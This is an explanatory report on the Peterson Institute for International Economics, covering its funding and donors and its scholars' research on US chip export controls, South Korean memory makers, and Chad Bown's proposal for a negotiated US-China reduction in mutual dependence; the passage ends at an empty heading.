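# The Peterson Institute for International Economics on AI, Trade and Export Controls

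## What is the Peterson Institute, and what are the controls it studies?

The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies trade, finance and the world economy. C. Fred Bergsten, an assistant secretary at the US Treasury under President Carter, founded it in 1981 with an initial $4 million from the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation concerned with ties to Europe. Peter G. Peterson, a former commerce secretary, was its first chairman. The institute took his name in 2006, after he played a large part in a fundraising campaign that gave it a sizable endowment. The economist Adam Posen succeeded Bergsten as president in January 2013 and still held the post in 2026.

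Most of the institute's publications are policy briefs, which are short papers that argue for a course of action, or working papers, which are longer research papers that economists circulate before a journal accepts them. Its fellows also write books, speak at public events and testify before Congress. The institute reported 55 employees and no lobbying on its tax return for the year to June 2024, according to Siviq's *Peter G Peterson Institute for International Economics*. Any influence it has comes from persuading officials, journalists and other economists.

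The institute has always favoured open trade. The return describes its mission as helping to make globalisation "beneficial and sustainable", and in a 2016 column for The New York Times the investor Steven Rattner called its building "the locker room of the Team Globalization and Free Trade cheering squad". The Peterson Institute for International Economics had already said, in a 2014 reply to a critic, that it had always acknowledged that freer trade hurts some workers, and it pointed to its own study of the North American Free Trade Agreement after 20 years. Still, export controls restrict trade, and the scholars assessing them here work at an institute where such restrictions are usually expected to be justified. The scholars don't have to follow a house position, though, and their conclusions are their own.

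### Money and donors

In the year to June 2024 the institute took in $14.8 million, 79% of it from contributions, and spent $16.5 million, according to the latest return in ProPublica's *Peter G Peterson Institute For International Economics*. Spending exceeded income for the fourth year running, but the institute had net assets of $96.0 million, including a $63.7 million endowment that supports the salaries and research of senior fellows. A note on the return describes the endowment as the core source of operating funds, independent of outside revenue. That seems to overstate its role, since the institute drew about $2.8 million from it that year, roughly a sixth of its spending, and still relies a good deal on donors from year to year.

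It is harder to find out who the donors are, because American nonprofits don't have to name them publicly on their tax returns. Foundations have to list the grants they make, though, so some donors can be identified from those lists. Granted AI, a grants database, lists $175,000 from the Smith Richardson Foundation in 2024, along with gifts from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation and a Leuschen foundation (a David Leuschen sits on the institute's board). Impala's page on the institute also lists Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

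Foreign governments have also given the Peterson Institute at least $1,725,019 since 2019, according to an unofficial copy of the Think Tank Funding Tracker. The tracker is run by the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military policy. The figure is a minimum because many think tanks disclose gifts only in ranges, and the tracker adds up the bottom of each range. It is much smaller than the Atlantic Council's $20.9 million or the Brookings Institution's $17.2 million.

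None of these records shows a chip, technology or AI company among the donors, but none rules it out. The tax return doesn't name donors. The tracker covers governments and Pentagon contractors. The grants databases draw on foundations' filings, so they would miss a gift made directly from a company's budget. The institute publishes its own donor list, but the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* rates it only "partially transparent" because the list includes a handful of anonymous donors, two of them in the top bracket of $250,000 and above. (Steven Weisman, the institute's vice president for publications, told Quincy that very few donors ask for anonymity.) A company's absence from the list would therefore be weak evidence that it gives nothing. The 2024 return lists Virginia Rometty, a former chief executive of IBM, and Dilhan Pillay Sandrasegara, who heads Singapore's state investment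 company Temasek, as directors, but serving on the board doesn't establish that a director or their company has donated.

If a chip company did turn up among the institute's donors, its stake in the subject would be worth knowing about but wouldn't make any particular estimate wrong. Chip companies also have different interests. A firm that sells AI chips gains if Washington loosens its rules, while an American maker of chipmaking equipment that has already lost its Chinese customers may gain if the Dutch and Japanese governments tighten theirs. In its 2014 reply, the institute defended itself by saying that its agreements with donors give them no right to influence conclusions, and that it posts backup materials online so that anyone can try to replicate the research. Publishing these materials is a good safeguard against skewed calculations. It does less about the worry Quincy raises, that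 scholars may avoid questions their funders would dislike, because replication can only check research that has been done.

### The scholars

Four people do most of the institute's work on AI, trade and export controls. Martin Chorzempa covers technology and China. Chad Bown, a former chief economist of the State Department, covers trade policy. Both have written on what the chip controls achieve. Mary Lovely studies supply chains, especially how firms and countries come to depend on China and what it would cost them to stop. Anton Korinek studies how AI may affect output, wages and the way economists measure both.

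### How an export control works

An export control is a government rule that forbids selling certain goods or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the controls on chips. A company that wants to sell a chip abroad first checks whether it meets a technical description on the control list, then where it is going, who will use it and what for. Any of these can make a licence necessary. For example, the Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, so a product that one Chinese firm can buy freely may be off limits to another.

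If an export needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the policy officials use to review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the licence unless the applicant can show a strong reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each sale and may attach conditions. A government can open or close a market by switching between the two, without changing the list of controlled goods.

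The technical description for AI chips rests mainly on a number called total processing performance, or TPP. To get it, one takes the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 dispute, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

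The main threshold for control is 4,800, so the H200 exceeds it more than three times over.

American rules also apply to some goods that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain items made abroad if American technology or software was used to make them.

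The controls focus on chips because training and running advanced AI models takes an enormous amount of computation, and the chips that do it well are very hard to make. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that these chips contain billions of tiny transistors, that only a few companies can manufacture them, and that they depend on a specialised high-bandwidth memory that is itself scarce. Economists call a stage of a supply chain a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Software and research papers have no equivalent chokepoint because anyone can copy them.

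Chipmaking equipment is a chokepoint one step earlier in the supply chain. If the United States blocked only finished chips, China could import the machines and make its own. The machines come mainly from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so an American ban works much better when the Dutch and Japanese governments join it.

### US policy from October 2022 to December 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making advanced chips. The controls covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia soon brought out versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips and much the same processing power. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under the controls. Japan and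 the Netherlands introduced their own limits on chipmaking equipment the same year. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment to the controls, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

The Biden administration's last big step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system and controlled some AI models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as well as chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies, and for a year and a half it was unclear which parts still applied. The Trump administration also halted sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for that market, in April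 2025, then reversed the decision in July.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that moved the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X, to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on security and supply.

By late February 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to China under the new rule. In mid-July the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). A sale needed Beijing's approval as well as an American licence, and both governments were deciding case by case. The Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in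 August under Chinese import licences. Each company's American allowance was thought to be 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Sales then picked up before stopping. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation of chips that includes the H200) to China in its third quarter. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecast included no more of these sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) and Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) both reported that shipments had stopped while US approval was still in place. For much of 2026, US policy permitted H200 sales but few chips were shipped, so low Chinese imports can't simply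 be attributed to US restrictions.

That same week, Washington also tightened the rules on remote access to chips. Chinese companies had been renting time on American chips in other countries' data centres, which the older controls on physical shipments did not clearly cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented a new rule as a way to close this route. Oddly, the agency's own announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. At about 15,800 TPP apiece, that is roughly 760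 H200s, a small installation by 2026 standards. The rule also counts computing power provided to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those places.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. It makes an exception for qualifying American-owned users. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

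In early December 2026 the United States still barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) noted when the remote-access rule came out. Sales of the H200 could still be licensed, but Nvidia's forecast included no shipments. On 3 December a Senate committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling. The November remote-access rule is in force but may change, as BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

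## What has the institute found about chip export controls?

The institute's scholars have made a good case that chip controls need support from allies to work, and that the controls impose costs on those allies. They haven't shown whether the controls hold China back in the long run, and Chad Bown, who has written the most on the subject, treats that as an open question. Most of their work is history, legal analysis and counts of government actions, which can explain how a policy operates but can't easily show what would have happened without it.

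### How Huawei led Washington to the equipment chokepoint

American chip companies asked for protection from Japanese competition in the 1980s. By 2019 more than a third of their revenue came from sales to companies in China, and they opposed the new tariffs and export controls. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown, 2020) uses trade statistics, industry data and the successive rules to explain how the government drew the companies into the trade war anyway.

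The first target was Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. American officials feared that Beijing could use Huawei's 5G equipment to collect data from foreign networks, so in May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. This did little to stop Huawei from getting chips. American exports made up only 5% of China's chip imports, and Huawei could turn to manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the American industry, looked at more than 50 critical chip components in a 5G network and found only three that might be hard to get outside the United States. The association had an obvious interest in showing the controls were futile, but officials soon changed the policy.

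In 2020 the Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule to make foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung choose between buying American chipmaking equipment and supplying Huawei. Three Californian firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, held more than 40% of the world market for that equipment, so the manufacturers could hardly do without it. In November 2020 Huawei announced that it was trying to sell part of its smartphone business, which Bown took as an implicit admission that the controls had had some effect. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang 2024) describes the discovery of this chokepoint as key to the October 2022 controls, which used it against China's chip industry as a whole.

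SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, complained that the May 2020 rules had already cost its members $17 million in sales to firms unrelated to Huawei. That is a small sum in an industry where a single lithography machine can cost more than $120 million. SEMI also worried that foreign customers would "design out" American technology to protect themselves from future rules, which is a more serious problem but would take years to show up in the data.

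Bown also asked whether the United States should have kept China dependent on American chips by selling it all but the most sophisticated ones, while withholding the equipment and design software it needs to make its own. American firms would then have kept the revenue that pays for their research, and Chinese manufacturers would still have been unable to upgrade. He also asked whether such a policy could survive continuing geopolitical conflict.

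### South Korea's plants in China

The controls can put companies in allied countries at risk, including South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. These two and the American company Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Chorzempa (2023), in *How US chip controls on China benefit and cost Korean firms*, argued that the controls largely spared the Korean companies' chip sales to China but endangered their factories there, which made around 40% of their memory chips.

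Some of the shares behind that average differ widely. According to The Diplomat (2023), SK Hynix made about half of its DRAM in China and 30% of its NAND, the memory that stores files when the power is off. Samsung made 40% of its NAND there.

These factories depend on equipment and servicing from the United States and from other countries that have their own controls. Chorzempa thought Washington was unlikely to cut off what the plants needed to keep running, but it had signalled that it wouldn't allow the new technology needed to upgrade them. Memory chips from different companies are close substitutes, so a plant stuck with old technology soon struggles to compete. He expected the plants in China to become uncompetitive within a few years, after which the companies would have to close or sell them and build replacements elsewhere at great expense, though with subsidies. Bown and Wang also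 saw "dimming long-term prospects" for foreign chipmakers' plants in China.

The South Korean chipmakers' plants in China have lasted so far. The *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025* (2026) from AMRO, a regional organisation that monitors Asian economies, still put their share at 30–40% of the firms' global output. Washington has since restricted what the two companies can send to these plants, but Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports* suggests that the short-term damage may be limited because demand for older types of memory is strong. Strong demand can keep an ageing factory profitable for a while, so Chorzempa's forecast will face a harder test when memory prices fall.

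The controls also help the Korean firms. Chorzempa saw a significant benefit in shutting out Chinese memory competitors, which need the same foreign equipment. The Korea Economic Institute of America reached a similar view in *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls and Their Implications to Korea*. Neither estimates how much the protection is worth, so it is hard to know whether it outweighs the cost of replacing the plants. The benefit depends on whether the controls hold Chinese memory makers back.

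### Why a ban on backfilling would be hard to enforce

In May 2023 China barred companies involved in key infrastructure projects from buying Micron's chips, saying Micron had failed a security review. Samsung and SK Hynix were the obvious replacements. The Korea Times (2023) reported that the White House had "quietly asked" Seoul to discourage them from backfilling, or taking over Micron's lost sales. An expert told the newspaper that Seoul regarded this as a decision for the companies to make case by case.

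The Asia Business Daily's *US-China Tech Competition Battlefield* reports that Chorzempa thought an agreement against backfilling would be hard to carry out because memory chips reach customers through distributors and other channels. So if Samsung receives a new order from China while the market is recovering, it can't readily tell whether the buyer has dropped Micron or needs more memory.

The two governments would also have to choose a sales baseline, and memory sales swing so much from year to year that any choice would favour someone. Suppose a Korean firm sold 100 units to China in a good year and 60 in a slump. If the baseline were 60, an ordinary recovery would count as backfilling, but if it were 100, the firm could take 40 units of Micron's business during a slump without breaking the agreement.

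Refusing orders would also be expensive for the memory makers. The Dutch equipment maker ASML could give up Chinese customers because it had plenty of others, but in 2023 the memory makers were in a slump with excess capacity, as The Diplomat noted. If the companies themselves agreed to preserve their market shares, they could face antitrust suits for collusion, so Chorzempa thought governments would have to make the deal, The Asia Business Daily reports. Bown and Wang recount that Samsung and Hynix had already pleaded guilty to fixing memory prices in 2004 and 2005, and that executives went to prison.

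China's ban therefore put pressure on the alliance but did Beijing little harm, since it could still buy similar chips from Korea. Bown and Wang describe the ban as driving a wedge between South Korean and American interests.

### Did the controls reduce Korean chip exports?

Chorzempa's claim that the controls largely spared Korean chip sales seems to conflict with the best-known statistical study of the question. In *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, Kim and Cho (2024) estimated that after October 2022, Korean chip exports to China and Hong Kong fell by 13.7% and memory exports by 31.9%. Their article appeared in the journal of the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank.

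They used monthly export records from January 2018 to March 2024, split into very narrow product categories. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(exports) = β₁ × after September 2020 + β₂ × after October 2022 + β₃ × after October 2023 + fixed effects + error

Each "after" term equals 1 for controlled chips going to China or Hong Kong once that round of controls has begun, and 0 otherwise. The fixed effects control for a country's usual purchases of each product, monthly changes in its purchases of all Korean goods, and monthly changes in worldwide sales of each product. Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient β means a proportional change of exp(β) − 1. For memory after October 2022, β₂ is −0.385, which gives the 31.9% fall.

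(The paper also reports falls of 26% for discrete devices, which are simple single-function components, and 43% for their parts. Those figures are the unconverted coefficients. The authors' own formula gives about 23% and 35%.)

This method controls for part of the memory downturn that began in 2022. If memory prices collapse everywhere, Korean exports to both China and Vietnam fall, and the worldwide product effect accounts for the drop. But if Chinese phone and server makers cut their memory orders more sharply than buyers elsewhere, the estimated effect of the controls includes the difference.

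A better comparison would set restricted chips against unrestricted ones. Kim and Cho tried to do this by matching American control codes to Korean customs codes, but about 92% of Korea's chip exports to China and Hong Kong fell under some control code, including many that the new rules did not block. They also couldn't find customs codes that matched the American category for advanced AI chips, so they had to use related ones. As a result, their "controlled" memory chips include nearly all Korean memory chips sold to China. When they ignored the control codes, the estimated fall in total chip exports was slightly larger, at about 15%. That would be surprising if the controls were the main cause, and Kim and Cho acknowledge that the codes may not capture the controls well.

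The September 2020 result is another reason for caution. Korea's memory exports to China rose by about a third after that round of controls, but pandemic demand and stockpiling are likelier causes than the restrictions on Huawei. The equation measures the October 2022 fall from this raised level. Adding the two coefficients (0.286 − 0.385) puts memory exports only about 9% below their level before September 2020.

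The unit price of memory exports to China fell by 34.6%, while the quantity hardly changed. Kim and Cho infer that Korean firms switched to cheaper chips to get around the controls. That is hard to reconcile with the timing, because the United States didn't restrict expensive high-bandwidth memory until December 2024, nine months after their data end. The AI boom may instead have increased the value of memory going to other countries, which would make Chinese purchases look cheap by comparison even if no exporter was avoiding a rule.

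The two studies can both be right. Chorzempa's claim probably describes what the rules restricted in mid-2023, and legal sales can still fall. For example, a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips needs less of the memory that goes with them. Kim and Cho's study is good evidence that Korean memory exports to China fell relative to exports elsewhere, but weak evidence that the controls caused most of the fall.

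The limits on high-bandwidth memory have since made Chorzempa's claim outdated in one respect. Experts told The Korea Times (2024) that the limits might help Korean firms in the long run by slowing Chinese development, but that the firms could also lose customers.

### Longer lists and reluctant allies

Meanwhile, the United States was adding Chinese entities to its export control and sanctions lists at a growing rate. Chorzempa, Lovely and Wan (2024), in *The rise of US economic sanctions on China*, built a dataset of these entities and found that the first Trump administration added three times as many as the previous four administrations, and the Biden administration added more still. Most were in high-tech sectors, especially electronics, defence and aerospace. Chorzempa, Lovely and Wan also criticise officials for choosing targets in secret, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable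 for the decisions.

The dataset measures how much Washington did, not how much it achieved. A new listing may cut off an important buyer, or it may just catch a company that has changed its name. Counting names can also miss large changes. In September 2025 the United States extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. The change reached an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. China retaliated, and new listings have since slowed sharply.

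These lists work better when allies adopt similar controls. Antonio Calcara and Peterson Institute trade scholar Jeffrey Schott (2025) compared American and European policy in a brief for a research centre in Brussels. They found that Europe had become warier of China but remained reluctant to match American controls, partly because it feared Chinese retaliation.

The European Union's rules make agreement harder. EU institutions set trade policy, but member states implement and enforce the regulation on exports with both civilian and military uses, so it is unclear who has the final say. The United States dealt directly with the Netherlands, the home of ASML, and the Dutch government adopted controls that are very similar to the American ones but formally separate.

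Calcara and Schott want the United States and the European Commission to coordinate more closely. One of their suggestions was to give every EU country the most favourable status under the AI Diffusion Rule in return for a supervisory role for the Commission. Washington abandoned the rule a month later, which ended that idea, but the division of powers that prompted it remains. They also write that Europe "may need to accept a continuation and deepening of export controls". Schott is therefore more accepting of the controls than his colleagues are in their studies.

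### Do the controls slow China or speed its self-reliance?

The case for the controls is that advanced chips are very hard to make, however much China wants to make them. A leading-edge factory costs about $20 billion, and five companies dominate the supply of equipment for it. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. To become self-reliant at the frontier, China would have to reproduce much of this supply chain while its foreign rivals kept improving. A Chinese chipmaker could make progress every year and still fall further behind. The controls should therefore be judged by how much computing power China can produce compared with Nvidia and its suppliers, rather than by whether Huawei's latest chip is better than its last.

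Some evidence supports this view. Kim and Cho cite an estimate that Huawei's global sales fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021, despite its efforts to stockpile chips. They also cite the economist Kazunobu Hayakawa's finding that American exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China declined after October 2022. Bown and Wang concluded in 2024 that Chinese firms did not lead in any part of the chip supply chain, and that SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, was still several years behind TSMC.

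But China was behind before the controls began. Bown and Wang attribute the gap partly to its late start in the 1990s and its firms' small scale and inexperienced staff. They also note that SMIC made certain advanced chips in 2023 despite years of American controls. The controls have clearly made it harder for China to catch up, as Bown and Wang say, but we can't infer how much harder from the size of the gap.

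The main argument on the other side is that controls give Chinese suppliers customers they couldn't have won on merit. Bown and Wang observe that many Chinese companies that used to buy American chips now have a reason to buy domestic ones. This could matter a great deal in an industry where firms learn by producing. They cite a study of DRAM from 1974 to 1992 in which the cost of each chip fell by 20% every time a firm's cumulative output doubled. At that rate, three doublings would cut costs almost in half:

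0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

But experience with older machines doesn't give a company an extreme ultraviolet machine. The learning effect is likely to be stronger for older chips, in which Chinese firms are already investing heavily. If they come to dominate that market, the controls will have protected an American lead in advanced chips while making the world more dependent on China for the ordinary chips in cars and appliances.

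Bown and Wang also point to a precedent from 1986, when the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that raised chip prices, and Korean and Taiwanese firms used the opening to enter the market. South Korea's share of American chip imports grew from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because foreign companies helped those newcomers and today's controls aim to deny China that kind of help. Micron licensed technology to Samsung, for example, and TSMC made chips that Philips had designed.

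Chinese subsidies don't settle the matter either, because the totals don't show how much of the spending was a response to American controls. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, reports estimates of €87 billion to €140 billion in government support for chips between 2014 and 2024, with plans for up to €60 billion more. China set up its main chip fund in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" targets the following year, well before the controls, though some of the later spending may be a response to them.

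China's retaliation is easier to trace. After the Netherlands announced limits on chipmaking equipment in June 2023, China, which produced 98% of the world's gallium, restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need. Teer (2025) argues in *Tech War 2.0* that much broader Chinese cuts to mineral exports in 2025 forced Washington to bargain over controls it had treated as non-negotiable. Estimates of the controls' benefits therefore have to include the damage China can do by cutting off supplies it controls.

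The institute's scholars do not give an overall verdict on the controls. Bown and Wang write that "it remains to be seen" how effective the efforts to limit China's chip technology will be, given the country's enormous market and capable scientists. Chorzempa and colleagues list faster Chinese innovation among the risks of isolating Chinese firms, alongside evasion and harm to American and allied innovation. They also acknowledge that the complexity of the controls makes it difficult to assess whether they work.

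The H200 episode of 2026 partly tests Bown's question about keeping China dependent. Washington was willing to license a powerful chip, though not its best ones, but Beijing held back import approvals for months. This suggests that loosening the controls won't by itself bring back China's reliance on American chips. It is less clear whether the controls caused Beijing's reluctance, because Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency since 2014 and might have acted the same way without them.

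## What does it propose, and how has its work figured in policy debates?

In the institute's most ambitious proposal, Bown calls for the United States and China to negotiate how they reduce their dependence on each other, instead of each trying to do it alone. The idea has received a good deal of publicity, but Washington has mostly moved in the opposite direction since he published it.

### Bown's bargain

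In 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs and restricted exports until shortages of essential inputs nearly forced carmakers around the world to stop production. Some of the missing parts were ordinary chips from Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands. In *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war* (2026), Bown blames policies that the two governments neither coordinated nor explained to each other. Both were trying to become less dependent, and he thinks they could do so at lower cost and with less risk of escalation if they agreed on how.

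If Washington pays for a new magnet factory to protect its carmakers without coordinating with Beijing, Beijing may conclude that it is about to lose its leverage and use it while it can. An agreed timetable would give both sides less reason to panic.

Bown takes his method from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty under which governments cut tariffs through rounds of bargaining. A large country acting alone has some reason to keep its tariffs, because foreign exporters often bear part of the cost by lowering their prices. It has more reason to cut them if its trading partners cut theirs too. Under GATT, governments therefore asked for lower tariffs on the goods their own firms exported and offered cuts of roughly equal value in return. One simple way to compare offers is:

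value of a concession = imports covered × tariff cut

By this measure, a 10-point tariff cut on $10 billion of imported cars matches a 5-point cut on $20 billion of imported machinery. If a government later broke its promise, its partners could withdraw concessions of similar value.

GATT members made matching concessions by opening their markets to each other, which increased trade. Bown proposes that the United States and China also make matching concessions, but with each accepting a smaller share of key sectors it dominates, so that the other depends on it less.

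### An invented example

Suppose China refines 90% of a metal used in car magnets, and American firms supply 90% of a certain chipmaking machine. (These numbers and terms are made up, not Bown's.) China agrees to let its share fall to 70% over five years. It promises not to undercut new refineries abroad or withhold the equipment they need. The United States has to offer something of equal value by letting Chinese firms develop and sell their own version of the machine.

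If the negotiators go by the value of trade, the United States gives up very little. Say it buys $2 billion of the metal each year, while China buys $20 billion of the machines. A 2-point fall in the American share is then enough to match China's 20 points:

0.20 × $2 billion = 0.02 × $20 billion = $0.4 billion

But a car factory can stop for want of a magnet worth a few dollars, so the value of trade is a poor guide to dependence. Suppose that losing all of the metal would cost American industry $60 billion a year, that losing all of the machines would cost Chinese industry $120 billion, and that smaller losses are proportional. Now the United States has to give up 10 points:

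0.20 × $60 billion = 0.10 × $120 billion = $12 billion

The same Chinese offer is worth five times as many points under the second measure, so each government would have reason to prefer the measure that favors it.

### Can anyone measure dominance?

Estimating the damage from a cutoff would be hard. Bown and Soumaya Keynes, a Financial Times columnist, discuss ways to find a country's weak points in their book *How to Win a Trade War*, published in spring 2026. On an EconoFact podcast about the book, also titled *How to Win a Trade War* (2026), Keynes said that companies may not have information about their suppliers or may not want to share it. In *Chained to China* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a better tool to map these risks.

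The answer also depends on the stage of production. Rooper (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in the Critical Mineral Supply Chain*, found that mining is spread across many countries, but China has most of the world's processing capacity for all but three of the minerals most relevant to advanced energy technologies. The research firm Rhodium Group adds that China's leverage is just as strong in products made from the minerals, such as magnets and wafers. A bargain that covered only refined metal could leave carmakers almost as exposed as before.

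US allies hold much of the dominance on the American side, so Washington can't give it away alone. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare the two sides' AI industries and rate China dominant in critical raw materials and the "G7+", meaning the United States and its allies, dominant in semiconductors. Washington can't promise China a share of ASML's market without Dutch agreement, for example. A two-country negotiation would therefore need the consent of several other governments.

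Import statistics can mislead as well. If a Vietnamese factory sells a $500 laptop to an American shop, customs records show $500 of imports from Vietnam, even if $200 of the value came from Chinese parts. Lovely and Wan (2026), in *Made with China*, trace this hidden Chinese content through American imports from 2007 to 2024. They use input-output tables, which record what each industry in each country buys from every other. The usual formula for such a calculation is:

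Chinese value added = v (I − A)⁻¹ f

f is the list of goods Americans import, A gives the inputs needed for each dollar of output, and v is the share of output that counts as value added in China (zero for industries elsewhere). The middle term equals I + A + A² + …, so it includes the laptop maker's suppliers, then their suppliers, and so on.

This is a much better measure of how far the two economies have separated, but it still measures dollar value, so a cheap, irreplaceable magnet hardly registers. Tables that group thousands of products into broad industries can hide it completely. Lovely and Wan recommend finding the actual chokepoints, building competitive alternative suppliers and the infrastructure to connect them to markets, and working with allies instead of forcing them into separate supply chains. This aim is narrower than general decoupling, and the United States could pursue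 it without China's agreement.

Bown (2026) found in *How did Trump's 2025 trade war affect the decoupling* that some supply chains move much faster than others. American imports of smartphones, laptops and games consoles held up in 2025 despite tariffs on Chinese production, because multinational firms already had alternatives in India and Vietnam. Importers of clothing and footwear did not make a similar switch. Much of the longer shift towards Taiwan and Mexico came from demand for AI data-centre equipment, so it wasn't strictly decoupling from China.

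### Would either side keep its promises?

The United States and China already tried a negotiated trade bargain in the "Phase One" agreement of 2020, in which China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports. Bown wrote in the title of a 2022 article, listed in his *Curriculum Vita* (2026), that China "bought none" of these extra exports. He told The Wire China that the agreement had left China's retaliatory tariffs in place, so Beijing would have had to tell companies to buy American goods despite them.

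A deal about market shares would also depend on companies, and Chinese companies don't always do what Beijing wants. Bown noted on the EconoFact podcast that Oppo and Vivo phones contain mainly Western technology, even though the government has pleaded with the two companies to use Chinese chips.

Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China?* reported in 2025 that Chinese leaders, for their part, doubted whether any agreement with the Trump administration would last. The administration's reversals on the H20 chip that year probably added to those doubts.

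China's aims pose a more basic problem, which Bown himself describes. In a 2020 speech on "dual circulation", President Xi Jinping described a future in which other countries rely on Chinese supply chains while China doesn't rely on theirs. A government with that goal would gladly accept a smaller American share in chips but would resist giving up its own share in minerals. It would agree to do so only if it feared American restrictions more than it valued its own leverage.

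GATT's method of enforcement also works less well here. A government can restore a tariff in a day, but it can't undo a refinery its rival has built. If American refineries took three years to build and Chinese chipmaking machines took ten, Washington could get what it wanted and then abandon the deal. Small steps, each conditional on the last, would reduce this risk but would also slow the process.

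Bown (2025), in *How export restrictions threaten economic security*, argued that countries trying to improve their collective security must also limit their use of export restrictions against each other. Otherwise, an American carmaker that replaces a Chinese supplier with one in an allied country could still lose its supplies in the next crisis.

The institute has continued to promote the idea. PIIE's *US-China cooperative interdependence* (2026), an October collection edited by Marcus Noland, includes a GATT-inspired reduction in dependence among its main recommendations and concludes that the two economies can't fully disentangle. But Bown doesn't seem to expect a deal soon. In May 2026 he and Keynes published a New York Times column headlined "Trump and Xi Would Need Personality Transplants to Get This Deal Done". Their book ends with several possible futures, including a grand trade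 agreement that comes only after the world economy has fragmented much further. Keynes thinks this could take decades, and Bown told EconoFact that Keynes is probably right.

### What the United States could do alone

*How to Win a Trade War* is mostly about what governments can do without such an agreement. Bown and Keynes used to think the best strategy in a trade war was not to fight. They now believe China's policies leave other countries little choice, so the aim is to fight while suffering as little damage as possible.

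Bown argues that China uses subsidies to buy market share, sometimes at the expense of more productive foreign firms. Other governments therefore have to ask whether their own subsidies will keep enough production outside China, as well as the question economists usually ask, which is whether a subsidy makes firms more productive. He thinks the tax credits in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, helped to get factories built. But the law gave companies such as Nvidia and AMD no strong reason to buy from those factories, and they kept buying from TSMC in Taiwan. Keynes made the same criticism in Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *The definitive guide to trade wars just dropped* (2026).

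One of the book's lessons is in tension with Bown's proposal. Keynes told EconoFact that a country that can't identify all its vulnerabilities may need a strength it can use against anyone who tries to bully it. For the United States, chip technology is the obvious candidate. Bown's bargain would have Washington give up some of that strength to become less vulnerable, which is a good trade only if the vulnerability actually shrinks.

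### Should AI chips be negotiable?

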